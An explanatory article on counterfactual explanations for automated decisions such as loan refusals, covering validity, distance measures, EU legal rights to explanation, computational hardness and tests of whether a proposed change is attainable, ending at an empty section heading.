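# Counterfactual explanations in machine learning: attainability, distance and actionability

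## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what is it for?

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different about a person for an automated system to reach another decision about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave an example that later writers repeat with variations: a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Most other explanations of automated decisions answer the question "why?", while Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe counterfactuals as answers to "why not?". For example, Alice did not qualify for a loan because she earns $20,000, and an income of $35,000 would have qualified her.

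Among the idea's forerunners, David Martens and Foster Provost had looked for the words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling it as adult content. Wachter and colleagues turned the idea into a general proposal for explaining automated decisions to the people they affect. Large neural networks have more than ten million adjustable numbers, and it is doubtful that anyone could usefully describe their workings to a lay person. A counterfactual avoids this problem because it mentions only facts about the person and the decision that would have followed from them.

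### A refused application

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income, debt, age and sex. These are features, and written as numbers in a fixed order, they form the applicant's feature vector, x. The lender's model is a function f that turns x into a single number, the score. Applicants whose score reaches a set threshold get the loan, and the others do not. A model used in this way to sort people into classes is called a classifier.

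Suppose the lender's score is income minus three times debt, both in thousands of pounds, and the threshold is 30. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £5,000 scores 30 − 3 × 5 = 15, so the lender refuses her. The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is exactly 30. On a chart of income against debt, it is a straight line (a neural network's boundary would bend), and her point is on the side where the lender refuses applicants.

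A counterfactual, x′, is a changed version of her data for which the model gives the desired decision. She has many, including an income of £45,000, no debt, or an income of £39,000 with a debt of £3,000. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) reprints a similar case from Ustun and colleagues, in which a refused applicant could go from five credit cards to three, cut her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

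A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's decision. Some of the candidates that a computer search proposes don't, so each one has to be run through the model to check. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish weak validity from strong validity. A counterfactual is weakly valid if this applicant would get a different decision with the new values in place of the old. It is strongly valid if everyone with those new values would get that different decision, whatever the rest of their data. An income of £45,000 is weakly valid for the applicant above but not strongly valid, since a person with that income and a debt of £10,000 still scores only 15. Advice to one person needs only weak validity. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual, and nearly all existing methods produce the same type, a set of new values that is enough to change the decision in a single case.

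Wachter and colleagues' definition adds the condition that "all other variables had remained constant". They could impose it because a counterfactual of this kind describes the model and makes no claim about the world. They compare this to trusting someone for being a Capricorn. The trust would vanish if the birth date turned out to be wrong, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Similarly, the lender's model would have approved an income of £45,000 whether or not higher earners repay their loans more often.

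### The search for the nearest counterfactual

With so many counterfactuals available, a method needs some ground for preferring one. Wachter and colleagues took theirs from the philosophy of "if" statements, in which David Lewis and others compare the actual world with the possible worlds closest to it, and they asked for the smallest change that does the job. Their method looks for the x′ that minimises

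λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's present data, which stays fixed, and x′ is the candidate that the search adjusts. The candidate's score is f(x′), and y′ is the score wanted, 30 in the example. The bracket is the gap between the two scores, and squaring it makes large gaps count for much more than small ones. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the candidate and the applicant's present data. This distance can be computed in many ways, and the choice has a large effect on which change the search finds. The weight λ sets how much a missed target matters compared with a long distance.

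Suppose the applicant's debt stays fixed and distance is the change in her income in thousands of pounds. With λ at 0.01, the best solution is to change nothing, because missing the target by 15 points adds only 2.25 to the total being minimised. With λ at 0.1, the search stops at an income of £40,000, which gives a score of 25 and another refusal. It reaches £44,500 at λ = 1 and £44,950 at λ = 10, and approaches £45,000 as λ grows. This is why Wachter and colleagues do not fix λ in advance. They solve for x′, then raise λ and solve again until the score is close enough to the target. When they looked for changes that would bring a diabetes risk model's score to 0.5, the explanations they published were for a score of 0.51. With a hard threshold, a miss this small can make a counterfactual invalid.

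An engineer trains a model by adjusting its internal weights while holding the data fixed, and finds a counterfactual by doing the reverse. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser able to train the model could also run this search. The search can settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so they started it from several random points and kept the best result. They suggested offering the other results as alternatives.

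The expression does not require x′ to resemble a person who could exist. Researchers use essentially the same computation to attack image classifiers, producing changes to a picture that a viewer can barely see but that flip its label. Wachter and colleagues concluded that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as for it to be close.

### Understanding, contesting and planning

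Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result later. A counterfactual that serves one of these purposes well may be useless for another.

To understand a decision, a person needs to know which facts about them it depended on, whether or not they can change those facts. A single counterfactual reveals only some of them. The applicant who is told about an income of £45,000 learns nothing about how her debt affected the decision, although each pound of debt counts three times as much in her score as a pound of income. A varied set of counterfactuals would tell her more.

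To contest a decision, she needs to find something wrong with it, such as a mistake in the data. European law lets people correct inaccurate records, but a company may hold tens of thousands of items about one person and need not say which ones affected the decision. If a counterfactual mentions income, she can check that record first. Holding everything else constant is reasonable here, since a clerk can mistype an income without mistyping anything else. Wachter and colleagues defended their method partly on that ground.

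The other possibility is that the model relied on something it should not have. "You would have been approved had you been a man" is strong evidence for a complaint, though useless as advice. An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows why. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, using data known to produce models biased against black students. For each of five students, they then searched for the smallest change to these inputs that would have led to an average prediction. The resulting counterfactuals changed only the exam score for the three white students, but also changed race to white for the two black students. Changing race adds to the distance, so the search would include that change only if it helped to reach the target, which means the prediction depended on race.

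A counterfactual that leaves out race or sex does not show that the model ignores it. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, even though the same network scored those students. A lender therefore cannot clear itself by producing a counterfactual that leaves out sex. Dependence on race or sex does not settle the legal question either, because the law sometimes accepts a justification for it. Wachter and colleagues also thought large-scale statistics were a better tool than individual explanations for finding systematic bias. The refused woman has evidence about her own case, which is usually what a complaint is about.

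Of the three purposes, only planning requires a counterfactual to be actionable, meaning that this particular person can bring it about through their own actions. A counterfactual offered as advice on how to get a better decision later is a recommendation, and the research literature calls the subject algorithmic recourse. Advice also depends on assumptions that a complaint about a past decision does not need. Pawelczyk and colleagues list four that Barocas and colleagues had identified: the model stays the same over time, the advice can ignore decisions in other parts of the person's life, changes in the data correspond to real actions, and the training data are enough to put different features on a common scale. The lender has at least some control over the first. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a company could freeze the model for each applicant, or promise by contract to approve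 anyone who meets the terms of the counterfactual within a set period.

### Protected and free features

Methods that produce recommendations usually divide the features into free features, which the search may change, and protected features, which it must leave as they are. In the expression above, x′ must equal x in every protected entry, and the minimisation runs over the remaining entries. Pawelczyk and colleagues give gender and age as typical inputs that some earlier methods held fixed, and they call such inputs immutable. Protecting a feature can never bring the nearest counterfactual closer, because it only removes candidates, and sometimes it leaves no counterfactual at all.

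"Protected" has another meaning in discrimination law, and Wachter and colleagues use the word in that sense when they write about race. The law forbids treating people unequally on the basis of a legally protected characteristic. The two categories only partly overlap. Sex and race usually belong to both. The date of a past default should be protected in a search because nobody can change it, but discrimination law doesn't cover it. Religion is a legally protected characteristic in many countries, although people do convert.

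If a search meant for recommendations treats sex as a protected feature and holds it fixed, it can never return "had you been a man". That is appropriate for advice, but a lender that runs only this search will never produce the counterfactual that could support a complaint. Anyone who wants to contest the decision has to let sex vary and search again. Even this works only if the model receives sex as an input. A model that infers sex from other data can treat women worse without sex appearing in any counterfactual.

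### The legal background

In the European Union these questions fall mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It permits significant decisions based solely on automated processing under a contract or with the person's consent, but the person may then ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. They may also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that these provisions gave people no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. The word "explanation" occurs only in a recital, a part of the preamble without legal force. They proposed that companies should give counterfactuals anyway.

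The Court of Justice of the EU, the bloc's highest court, has since read the regulation more generously. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a mobile operator had refused a woman in Austria a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The rules on automated decisions applied even though one company made the assessment and another refused the contract, because the Court had ruled in *SCHUFA* (2023) that scoring is itself an automated decision where, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises it, a third party "draws strongly" on the score. The Court recognised here a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies that right. A company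 that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

For profiling of this kind, the Court of Justice of the EU wrote that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to inform the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This allows a national court to accept a counterfactual explanation, or another kind, but does not require anyone to supply one. Nor does the variation have to be small or within the person's power. The Court said the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view and contest the decision. The law gives less support to explanations that help people plan how to get a different result. Wachter and colleagues found that the GDPR does not address this use directly, and could point only to official guidelines that mention tips on how to lower an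 insurance premium.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act provides a newer right to an explanation. A person whom a decision affects significantly and, in their view, adversely can ask whoever used the AI system to explain clearly its role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in its Annex III, and Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, notes that credit assessment of individuals counts as high-risk. Article 86 became applicable on 2 August 2026. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify those systems as high-risk. The right therefore formally applies before the classification on which it depends, and it is doubtful whether a refused borrower could rely on it before December 2027. Even then, the Act will cover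 systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that keeps its old scoring model could stay outside Article 86 for years, though the GDPR would still apply.

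## How does the choice of distance decide which change is proposed?

The applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £5,000 could get her loan with an income of £45,000, or with an income of £39,000 and a debt of £3,000. The distance measure determines which of the two is closer to her present data.

### Four measures of a change

Write δ for the list of changes, x′ − x, with one entry per feature. For any p of at least 1, the L^p distance is

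‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + …)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the Lp distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes. With p = 2, it is Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line. As p grows, the largest change increasingly dominates the total, and L∞ is the size of the largest change alone. L0 counts the features that change. Although it is called the L0 norm, it is not a norm in the mathematical sense of a measure of length, because doubling every change should double the length but leaves the count the same.

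The option that combines more income with less debt changes one feature by 9 and the other by 2, both in thousands of pounds. Its distance is 2 under L0, 11 under L1, about 9.2 under L2 and 9 under L∞. Raising income alone by 15 has a distance of 1 under L0 and 15 under the other three. Raising income alone is therefore the closer change under L0, but the combination is closer under the other three.

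### The shortest way across a straight boundary

For a linear model, the nearest counterfactual can be worked out by hand. Suppose another lender gives applicants 3 points for each £1,000 of income and 4 for each £1,000 of savings. The score is w·x + b, where w = (3, 4) holds the weights and w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b is set so that the decision boundary is at a score of zero. An applicant who is 5 points short has w·x + b = −5 and needs a change δ for which w·δ = 5.

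A standard result, Hölder's inequality, limits how far a change of a given length can raise the score:

w·δ ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Some change always reaches this limit, so the shortest distance to the boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

For L2, q is also 2, and the length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance is 5/5 = 1. The best change points in the same direction as w and equals (0.6, 0.8), or £600 more income and £800 more savings.

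For L1, q is infinite, so the denominator is the largest weight, 4. Every pound of change adds the same amount to the distance, so the closest counterfactual changes only the feature that adds the most points per pound. Savings rise by £1,250, income stays the same, and the distance is 1.25.

For L∞, q is 1 and the denominator is 3 + 4 = 7. The distance is the largest single change, so once one feature has moved, the other can move just as far without adding to the distance. Both rise by 5/7, about £714.

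Now suppose the lender starts recording income in units of £2,000. Everyone's income figure halves, so its weight has to double to 6 to keep the scores the same. The applicant's income, savings and refusal are unchanged. But income now has the largest weight, so the smallest change under L1 is to raise income by 5/6 of a unit, or £1,667, and leave savings as they are.

| Distance | Change proposed with income in units of £1,000 | Change proposed with income in units of £2,000 |
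|---|---|---|
| L1 | savings +£1,250 | income +£1,667 |
| L2 | income +£600, savings +£800 | income +£1,154, savings +£385 |
| L∞ | income +£714, savings +£714 | income +£1,000, savings +£500 |

L1 also tends to concentrate the change in nonlinear models. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, estimated the smallest changes that would make a neural network mislabel a picture. With p near 1 the changes fell on a few pixels, and with large p they spread over the whole image. The linear analysis also applies to a curved boundary that is nearly flat around its closest point, with w replaced by the model's gradient there, which lists how fast the score responds to each feature. Franceschi and colleagues also point out that L2, unlike the other L^p distances, does not change when the axes are rotated. It can still change when a feature's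 unit changes, because that stretches an axis.

Models built from decision trees divide the space of features into boxes and give everyone in a box the same decision. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) describes a method that finds the closest box with the desired decision and moves the person to its edge. For any one box, moving each feature just far enough to enter is the shortest route under every L^p distance. But which box is closest can depend on the distance used. If one box requires a change of 3 in income and another requires changes of 2 in both income and savings, the income-only box is closer under L1 (3 against 4), while the other is closer under L2 (about 2.8 against 3).

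The distance also affects how much an applicant can learn about the model. The L2 counterfactual above changes income and savings in the ratio 3 to 4, which is the ratio of their weights. The L1 counterfactual shows only that savings weigh more than income. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) confirms that the number of counterfactuals someone needs to reconstruct a linear classifier depends on the norm. So a lender that wants to keep its formula secret has a reason to prefer L1, regardless of which distance suits its applicants.

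### Putting features on a common scale

The usual remedy for the problem with units is to divide each change by a measure of how much the feature varies in the data. This can be the range (the highest value minus the lowest), the standard deviation, or the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of people's distances from the median value.

These can give very different results. Suppose five people earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £35,000 and £200,000. The range is £180,000, the standard deviation about £69,000 and the MAD £5,000. Dividing a £15,000 raise by each of these gives 0.08, 0.22 and 3. If the richest person earned £40,000 instead, the same raise would count as 0.75, 2.1 and 3. A single rich person can make a raise look small under the range or the standard deviation, but hardly affects the MAD.

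Wachter and colleagues recommended L1 divided by the MAD as a first choice, partly for this reason and partly because L1 tends to change few features, which makes the result easier to explain. Their law school experiment shows how much the choice matters. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3, and the network predicted below-average results. Under plain squared Euclidean distance, the search proposed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends around 4, and an exam score of 20.6. A point of grade average counted the same as a point on the exam, although exam scores vary far more. After scaling by the standard deviation, the proposal was 2.9 and 34.1. L1 with the MAD left the grade average at 2.7 and asked for an exam score of 34.9. (The formula printed for the scaled Euclidean distance divides the squared change by the standard deviation and not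 by its square, which would leave some dependence on units.)

The MAD is zero if more than half of the people share the same value, so it can't be used as a divisor. This happens with capital gains in Adult, a widely used set of US census records, because most people report none. In such cases, the evaluation in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) uses a unit specified for the feature, or 0.000001 if there is none. Some numerical features can then contribute enormous distances, particularly on Adult.

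All three scales assume that differences between people show how much one person can change. Savings vary widely between people, so a large change in savings counts as modest, even for someone who has nothing left to save at the end of the month. Other methods count the percentiles a person would have to climb, which still compares her with other people. A catalogue of evaluation measures by DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists many more distances.

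Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations. Its formula is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. Suppose income and savings both have a standard deviation of 1 in the units used, and a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by 1 then gives a distance of about 1.05. Raising income alone by 1 gives 1.67, although it is the smaller change by any L^p distance with finite p. Raising income by 1 while savings fall by 1 gives 3.16, because few people in the data combine a high income with low savings. For the applicant who is 5 points short, with income again in units of £1,000, the nearest counterfactual becomes about £700 more income and £720 more savings.

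Mahalanobis distance does not depend on the units used to measure each feature. However, using it assumes that features correlated across the population will also change together in one person. Savings and income may be correlated, for example, but saving more does not get an applicant a raise.

These scales come from the data, not the model. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the chosen distance may not match the similarity the model uses. It adds that any distance may be unsound if what people want from a counterfactual conflicts with the basic properties of distances. Symmetry is one such property. The distance from £1,000 of savings to £10,000 is the same as the distance back, but spending the money is much easier than saving it.

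### Changes of category

Occupations have no natural position on a number line, so a common approach is one-hot encoding, which gives every occupation its own column and puts a 1 in the column for the person's occupation and a 0 in the rest. If a nurse becomes a teacher, one entry falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, so the L2 distance is √(1² + 1²) = √2. The distance is the same if the nurse becomes a surgeon or an astronaut. Every change of occupation also has an L1 distance of 2 and an L∞ distance of 1. Sumiya and Shouno (2024), in *Model-Based Counterfactual Explanations Incorporating Feature Space Attributes for Tabular Data*, object that one-hot encoding places a high school graduate as far from a college degree as from a PhD.

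A search that adjusts numbers smoothly can also produce values that match no category. In the law school data, race was coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, and Wachter and colleagues at first got counterfactuals with a race of 0.3 or −1.0. They then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the result closer to the original data point. That works for one feature with two values, but ten such features would take 1,024 runs.

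Sumiya and Shouno prefer target encoding, which replaces each category with the average outcome of the people in it. If 20% of high school graduates, 40% of college graduates and 60% of PhDs in the data earn over $50,000, the three levels become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a PhD is now twice as far from high school as a college degree is. But this distance measures how similar the average outcomes are, not how hard it is to switch categories. If farmers and nurses have the same average outcome, the distance between the two occupations is zero.

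Another approach is to add a fixed penalty for each change of category. *ElliCE* (2026) defines a mixed distance that does this, inspired by the older Gower's distance, with an optional weight for each categorical feature. Someone still has to decide how large a change in income should count as equal to a change of occupation. *P²CE* (2026) avoids relying on a single conversion between features by using several distances, including the average scaled change in the numerical features, the largest such change and the number of features changed. It looks for counterfactuals that cannot be improved on one distance without getting worse on another. The person can then choose among several counterfactuals instead of receiving just one. *FlowCF* (2026) counts changed categorical and numerical features separately in its evaluation.

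The way methods treat categorical features may already be skewing their advice. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) compared which features different methods change on the Adult dataset. DiCE, which looks for several different counterfactuals at once, and C-CHVAE, which searches a latent space, mostly changed numerical features: age, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. This suggests that both methods overlook usable changes of category, though the comparison does not isolate the distance as the cause.

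### Closeness between possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues borrowed their idea of the smallest change from philosophy, where closeness means similarity between possible worlds rather than the length of a vector. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) holds that, for any possible A, "if A were the case, C would be" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but without C. This requires only an ordering of worlds, not a numerical distance between them. Lewis left the ordering vague on purpose, because different contexts call for different ones.

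The philosopher Kit Fine had objected with the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust". It seems true, assuming the button worked. Yet a world in which a small fault stops the missiles looks far more like ours than a world in ruins, which would make the sentence false. Lewis replied that everyday resemblance is the wrong standard. He put four considerations in order of importance:

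1. avoiding large and widespread violations of the laws of nature
2. maximising the region of space and time in which the facts match perfectly
3. avoiding even small violations of those laws
4. approximate similarity of fact, which counts for little or nothing

L1 and L2 measure almost exactly the approximate similarity of fact that Lewis ranked last. Under both, an income of £31,000 is closer to £30,000 than £45,000 is. L0 is a little closer to his view, since it counts the features that don't match perfectly. None of these distances depends on the laws of nature.

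Similarity also has a different role in Lewis's theory, where it determines whether a counterfactual is true. For a lender's decision, running the model shows whether a counterfactual is true, and distance only determines which of the many true ones the applicant receives. A badly chosen distance can therefore give her an explanation that is true but useless to her.

*Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) interprets Lewis's similarity as a distance or norm on the space of features. Wachter and colleagues, more cautiously, acknowledged that philosophers had never agreed on a metric and thought the choice should depend on the case, including what the person can do. Lewis worked in the opposite direction from most engineers, starting from counterfactuals that people already accept and looking for a similarity relation to fit them. A lender could do the equivalent by collecting advice that applicants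 and loan officers consider sensible and fitting the distance to it.

There may be no neutral way to combine the features. Arrow's theorem concerns the impossibility of merging individual preferences into a coherent collective ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Morreau adapts the theorem to argue that separate respects of similarity cannot be merged into an overall similarity either. L^p distances do produce an overall ranking, but only because someone has first chosen the scales, which set how much of one feature equals how much of another.

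### A distance derived from the population

Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, tried to derive the distance from an assumption about how a person and their counterfactual are related. They show that, for a linear model, the usual search with squared Euclidean distance amounts to picking the most probable point under a bell curve. Before the desired decision is taken into account, this curve is centred on the applicant. The curve does not depend on where other people are, so the search can propose a point where there are none.

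Their alternative treats the applicant and the counterfactual as two draws from the same population, with a correlation set by a number α between 0 and 1. If the data follow a normal distribution, the search minimises a Mahalanobis distance from the point αx + (1 − α)μ, where x is the applicant and μ is the population average. With α at 0.8 and an average income of £40,000, the search measures distance from £32,000 for an applicant who earns £30,000.

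Strictly speaking, this is no longer a distance from the applicant, since leaving her data unchanged does not give zero. It also favours changes towards the average, whether people start above or below it. If someone earns £60,000, it would measure distance from £56,000, so the search would favour a small pay cut unless the model's score or the other features outweighed it.

Williams and colleagues put the new distance into four existing methods and tested each on four data sets. They measured how many of the five data points closest to each counterfactual had the desired outcome. That share rose in all sixteen comparisons. For the method of Wachter and colleagues, it rose from 6% to 12% on Adult, so most neighbours still had the wrong outcome, and from 18% to 42% on data about rice varieties. As expected, Euclidean distance from the original data increased in fifteen of the sixteen comparisons.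 On a set of home-equity loans, the average number of unnecessary changes in the Wachter method's counterfactuals rose from 1.8 to 6.9, because the directions in which those applicants vary most are only weakly related to the decision.

In an online survey, people compared explanations from this approach with those from DiCE and from FACE, which picks its counterfactuals from the data. They showed no statistically significant preference on a German credit data set or on Adult, but they preferred DiCE to FACE on a synthetic lung cancer data set. In 28 of the 430 credit comparisons, respondents said they had chosen an explanation mainly because it was more detailed, and in only 2 because it changed less. Respondents were judging which explanation was more satisfying, and none of them had to carry out the changes.

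### Finding the nearest counterfactual

A lender that has chosen a distance may still be unable to compute the nearest counterfactual. Linear classifiers don't pose this problem. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) explains that with Euclidean distance the search is a convex problem, so any solution it settles on is the best one.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results for other models. The problem is also easy for single decision trees. It is NP-hard for collections of trees and for neural networks built from ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. This means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which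 is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

The choice of distance can affect how hard it is to compute the nearest counterfactual. A nearest-neighbour classifier decides by a vote among the most similar people in its data. If the features are continuous, finding the nearest counterfactual for such a model takes polynomial time under L2 but is NP-hard under L1, which Wachter and colleagues chose because it gives simple explanations. If all the features are yes-or-no, the problem is hard under either distance.

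Even a near-optimal answer is hard to compute in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues proved this for the expression that Wachter and colleagues minimise, when the features are yes-or-no. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best one, where n is the size of the model and p(n) can be any polynomial. For a model with 100 nodes, p(n) = n gives a factor of 2^100. This holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, collections of trees and nearest-neighbour models.

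The exact method in *Counterfactual Maps* does not contradict this, because it requires knowing the boxes, and their number can grow very quickly. Thirty trees that each make a single cut, each on a different feature, produce more than a billion boxes.

These are worst-case results, and the new proofs do not cover continuous features such as income, for which much remains open. Artelt and colleagues note that quick searches often find useful counterfactuals without finding the nearest one, and suggest aiming for reasonable properties instead of the optimum. The advice then depends on the search program as well as the distance, so two lenders using the same model and distance could give the same applicant different advice. She cannot tell from the advice whether a smaller change would have been enough. For a small model, the lender can find out by using a solver to check whether any valid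 counterfactual lies within a given distance, then reducing that distance step by step.

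## When is a counterfactual attainable?

The nearest valid counterfactual may not match any real person. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk and colleagues report the advice two methods gave a refused borrower, aged 36, with a monthly income of 2,700 who had paid 30 to 59 days late three times. Growing Spheres, which samples points increasingly far from the applicant until the decision changes, proposed an income of 2,699.92, 2.77 late payments and −0.13 real-estate loans. The method of Ustun and colleagues proposed one fewer payment that was 30 to 59 days late, but two that were 60 to 89 days late, where the borrower had none. Those numbers are possible, but the combination is odd. Wachter and colleagues had already suggested changing income together with career to keep the result realistic.

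### The resemblance to attacks on classifiers

Inputs altered just enough to fool a model, like the pictures that trick image classifiers, are called adversarial examples. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when a search for counterfactuals and an attack find the same point. For a linear model with its boundary at a score of zero, an attack named DeepFool changes the input x by

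−f(x) w / ‖w‖²

where w holds the weights and ‖w‖ is their Euclidean length. For the applicant who was 5 points short, with weights of 3 for income and 4 for savings, this gives 5/25 × (3, 4). That is £600 more income and £800 more savings, exactly the counterfactual that Euclidean distance gave her.

They also compared the methods on Adult and on COMPAS, a set of US criminal justice records. For each person, they ranked the features by how much the counterfactual changed each one, then compared this ranking with the one for the attack. When the two methods were of the same type, the average rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means an identical order. They allowed every feature to change, which real advice would not do.

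Counterfactual explanations resemble adversarial examples even when the search is limited to realistic profiles. For example, the latent-space method C-CHVAE solves the same problem as an attack designed to find natural-looking adversarial examples, if both use the same generative model and no feature is protected.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, but argue that they differ semantically. Altering a few pixels in a picture doesn't change the object it shows, whereas an applicant who actually earns £600 more has changed something that matters to a lender. The search itself does not distinguish between these two kinds of change.

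### Three conditions

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, ask for more than closeness. They define a counterfactual as attainable if it is

1. a close suggestion that is not a local outlier,
2. similar to people whom the model classifies correctly, and
3. low in total percentile shift, which measures how far the person would have to move relative to everyone else.

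The first two conditions concern plausibility, and the third concerns effort. The definition sets no cut-offs, so in practice attainability is a matter of degree.

The test for outliers comes from Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*. It uses only people who have the desired outcome and whom the model classifies correctly. For a lender, these are applicants whom the model approves and who did repay. Let a₀ be the one closest to the counterfactual x′, and let a₁ be the one closest to a₀. The outlier ratio is

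P(x′) = d(x′, a₀) / d(a₀, a₁)

Suppose a counterfactual has an income of £45,000, the closest such person earns £46,000, and that person's closest neighbour earns £48,000, all with the same debt. The ratio is 1/2. If the closest person instead earned £51,000 and their closest neighbour £53,000, the ratio would be 6/2 = 3, and the counterfactual would stand apart from the group. Laugel and colleagues call this test "proximity", which is confusing because the word usually refers to closeness to the applicant.

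On measurements of iris flowers, the ratio was 0.82 for a counterfactual from Growing Spheres, which looks for the nearest one, and 12.98 for a counterfactual from HCLS, which looks for the most confident prediction within a maximum distance. The nearest counterfactual is therefore not always the outlier, since in this case the search for a confident prediction led to a region without data.

A ratio based on one neighbour is unreliable. If one approved borrower earns £500,000 more than anyone else in the group, a counterfactual £100,000 away from that person gets a ratio of 0.2, which makes it look attainable. If two people have identical data, the denominator can be zero. The ratio is a simplified form of the local outlier factor, a standard measure for detecting anomalies that can average over several neighbours. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) uses that fuller version.

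### Pockets without people

A flexible model may approve a small pocket of profiles in which it has seen nobody, even when real people are close by. To detect such pockets, Laugel and colleagues ask whether a chain of points

x′ = e₀, e₁, …, e_N = a

leads from the counterfactual to a correctly classified person a with the desired outcome. Each point must be less than ε from the next, and the model must give every point the desired decision. A counterfactual with such a chain is connected. The choice of ε matters, because long steps can jump over a strip of refusals.

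*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) reports that between 29% and 81% of test cases, depending on the data and the model, had at least one unconnected counterfactual nearby. The researchers sampled the region around each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified case of another class. On one housing dataset, the share of test cases with an unconnected counterfactual was 63% with a random forest and 29% with another type of classifier.

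Three existing methods were then tested on the cases where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unconnected. Although these unconnected pockets are common, most of the methods' proposals avoided them. On two small test sets, 63% to 83% of the proposals were connected, and on housing and criminal justice data, 84% to 100% were.

Logistic regression, a linear model that many lenders use, has no such pockets. All its approvals lie on one side of a straight boundary, so a straight line between any two of them stays on that side. Laugel and colleagues' test therefore finds flaws in a model's boundary but does not detect empty space, because a chain may pass through regions with no real applicants as long as the model approves every step.

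Pawelczyk and colleagues instead use the test to check that a counterfactual connects to regions with plenty of data. Their formula requires the desired decision only at the two ends of the chain. This works if the steps in between are people in the data set, but if they could be invented points, a chain could join any two profiles.

### Counting percentiles

For the third condition, let Q_j(v) be the percentage of people whose value for feature j is v or less. Pawelczyk and colleagues measure the difficulty of a change in two ways:

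total shift = Σ_j |Q_j(x′_j) − Q_j(x_j)|

maximum shift = max_j |Q_j(x′_j) − Q_j(x_j)|

Both run over the free features. These are the L1 and L∞ distances again, with percentiles in place of pounds.

Their example is a hypothetical 22-year-old without a college degree who has been refused credit. Two methods each suggest a pair of changes:

| | Changes | Percentile shifts | Total | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
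| First method | card debt $5,000 to $3,500; savings $200 to $600 | 20 and 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Second method | monthly income $2,500 to $10,000; loans elsewhere 5 to 2 | 55 and 20 | 75 | 55 |

The first suggestion is also connected and not an outlier, while the second fails both tests. (In the original, the percentile for card debt rises as the debt falls, which is impossible for a share of people at or below a value. The totals are unaffected, because only the size of each shift counts.)

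Quadrupling one's income at 22 is clearly harder than saving $400, so the measure gives the right answer here, but it can also mislead. Suppose 30% of applicants earn between £29,000 and £31,000, and 2% earn between £100,000 and £150,000. A £2,000 raise across the first range counts as 30 points, while a £50,000 raise across the second counts as 2. The measure gives each pound of change the most weight where applicants are most concentrated, which is also where a counterfactual is most likely to pass the outlier test. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, had warned against taking a common scale from the training data alone.

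### The empty corner

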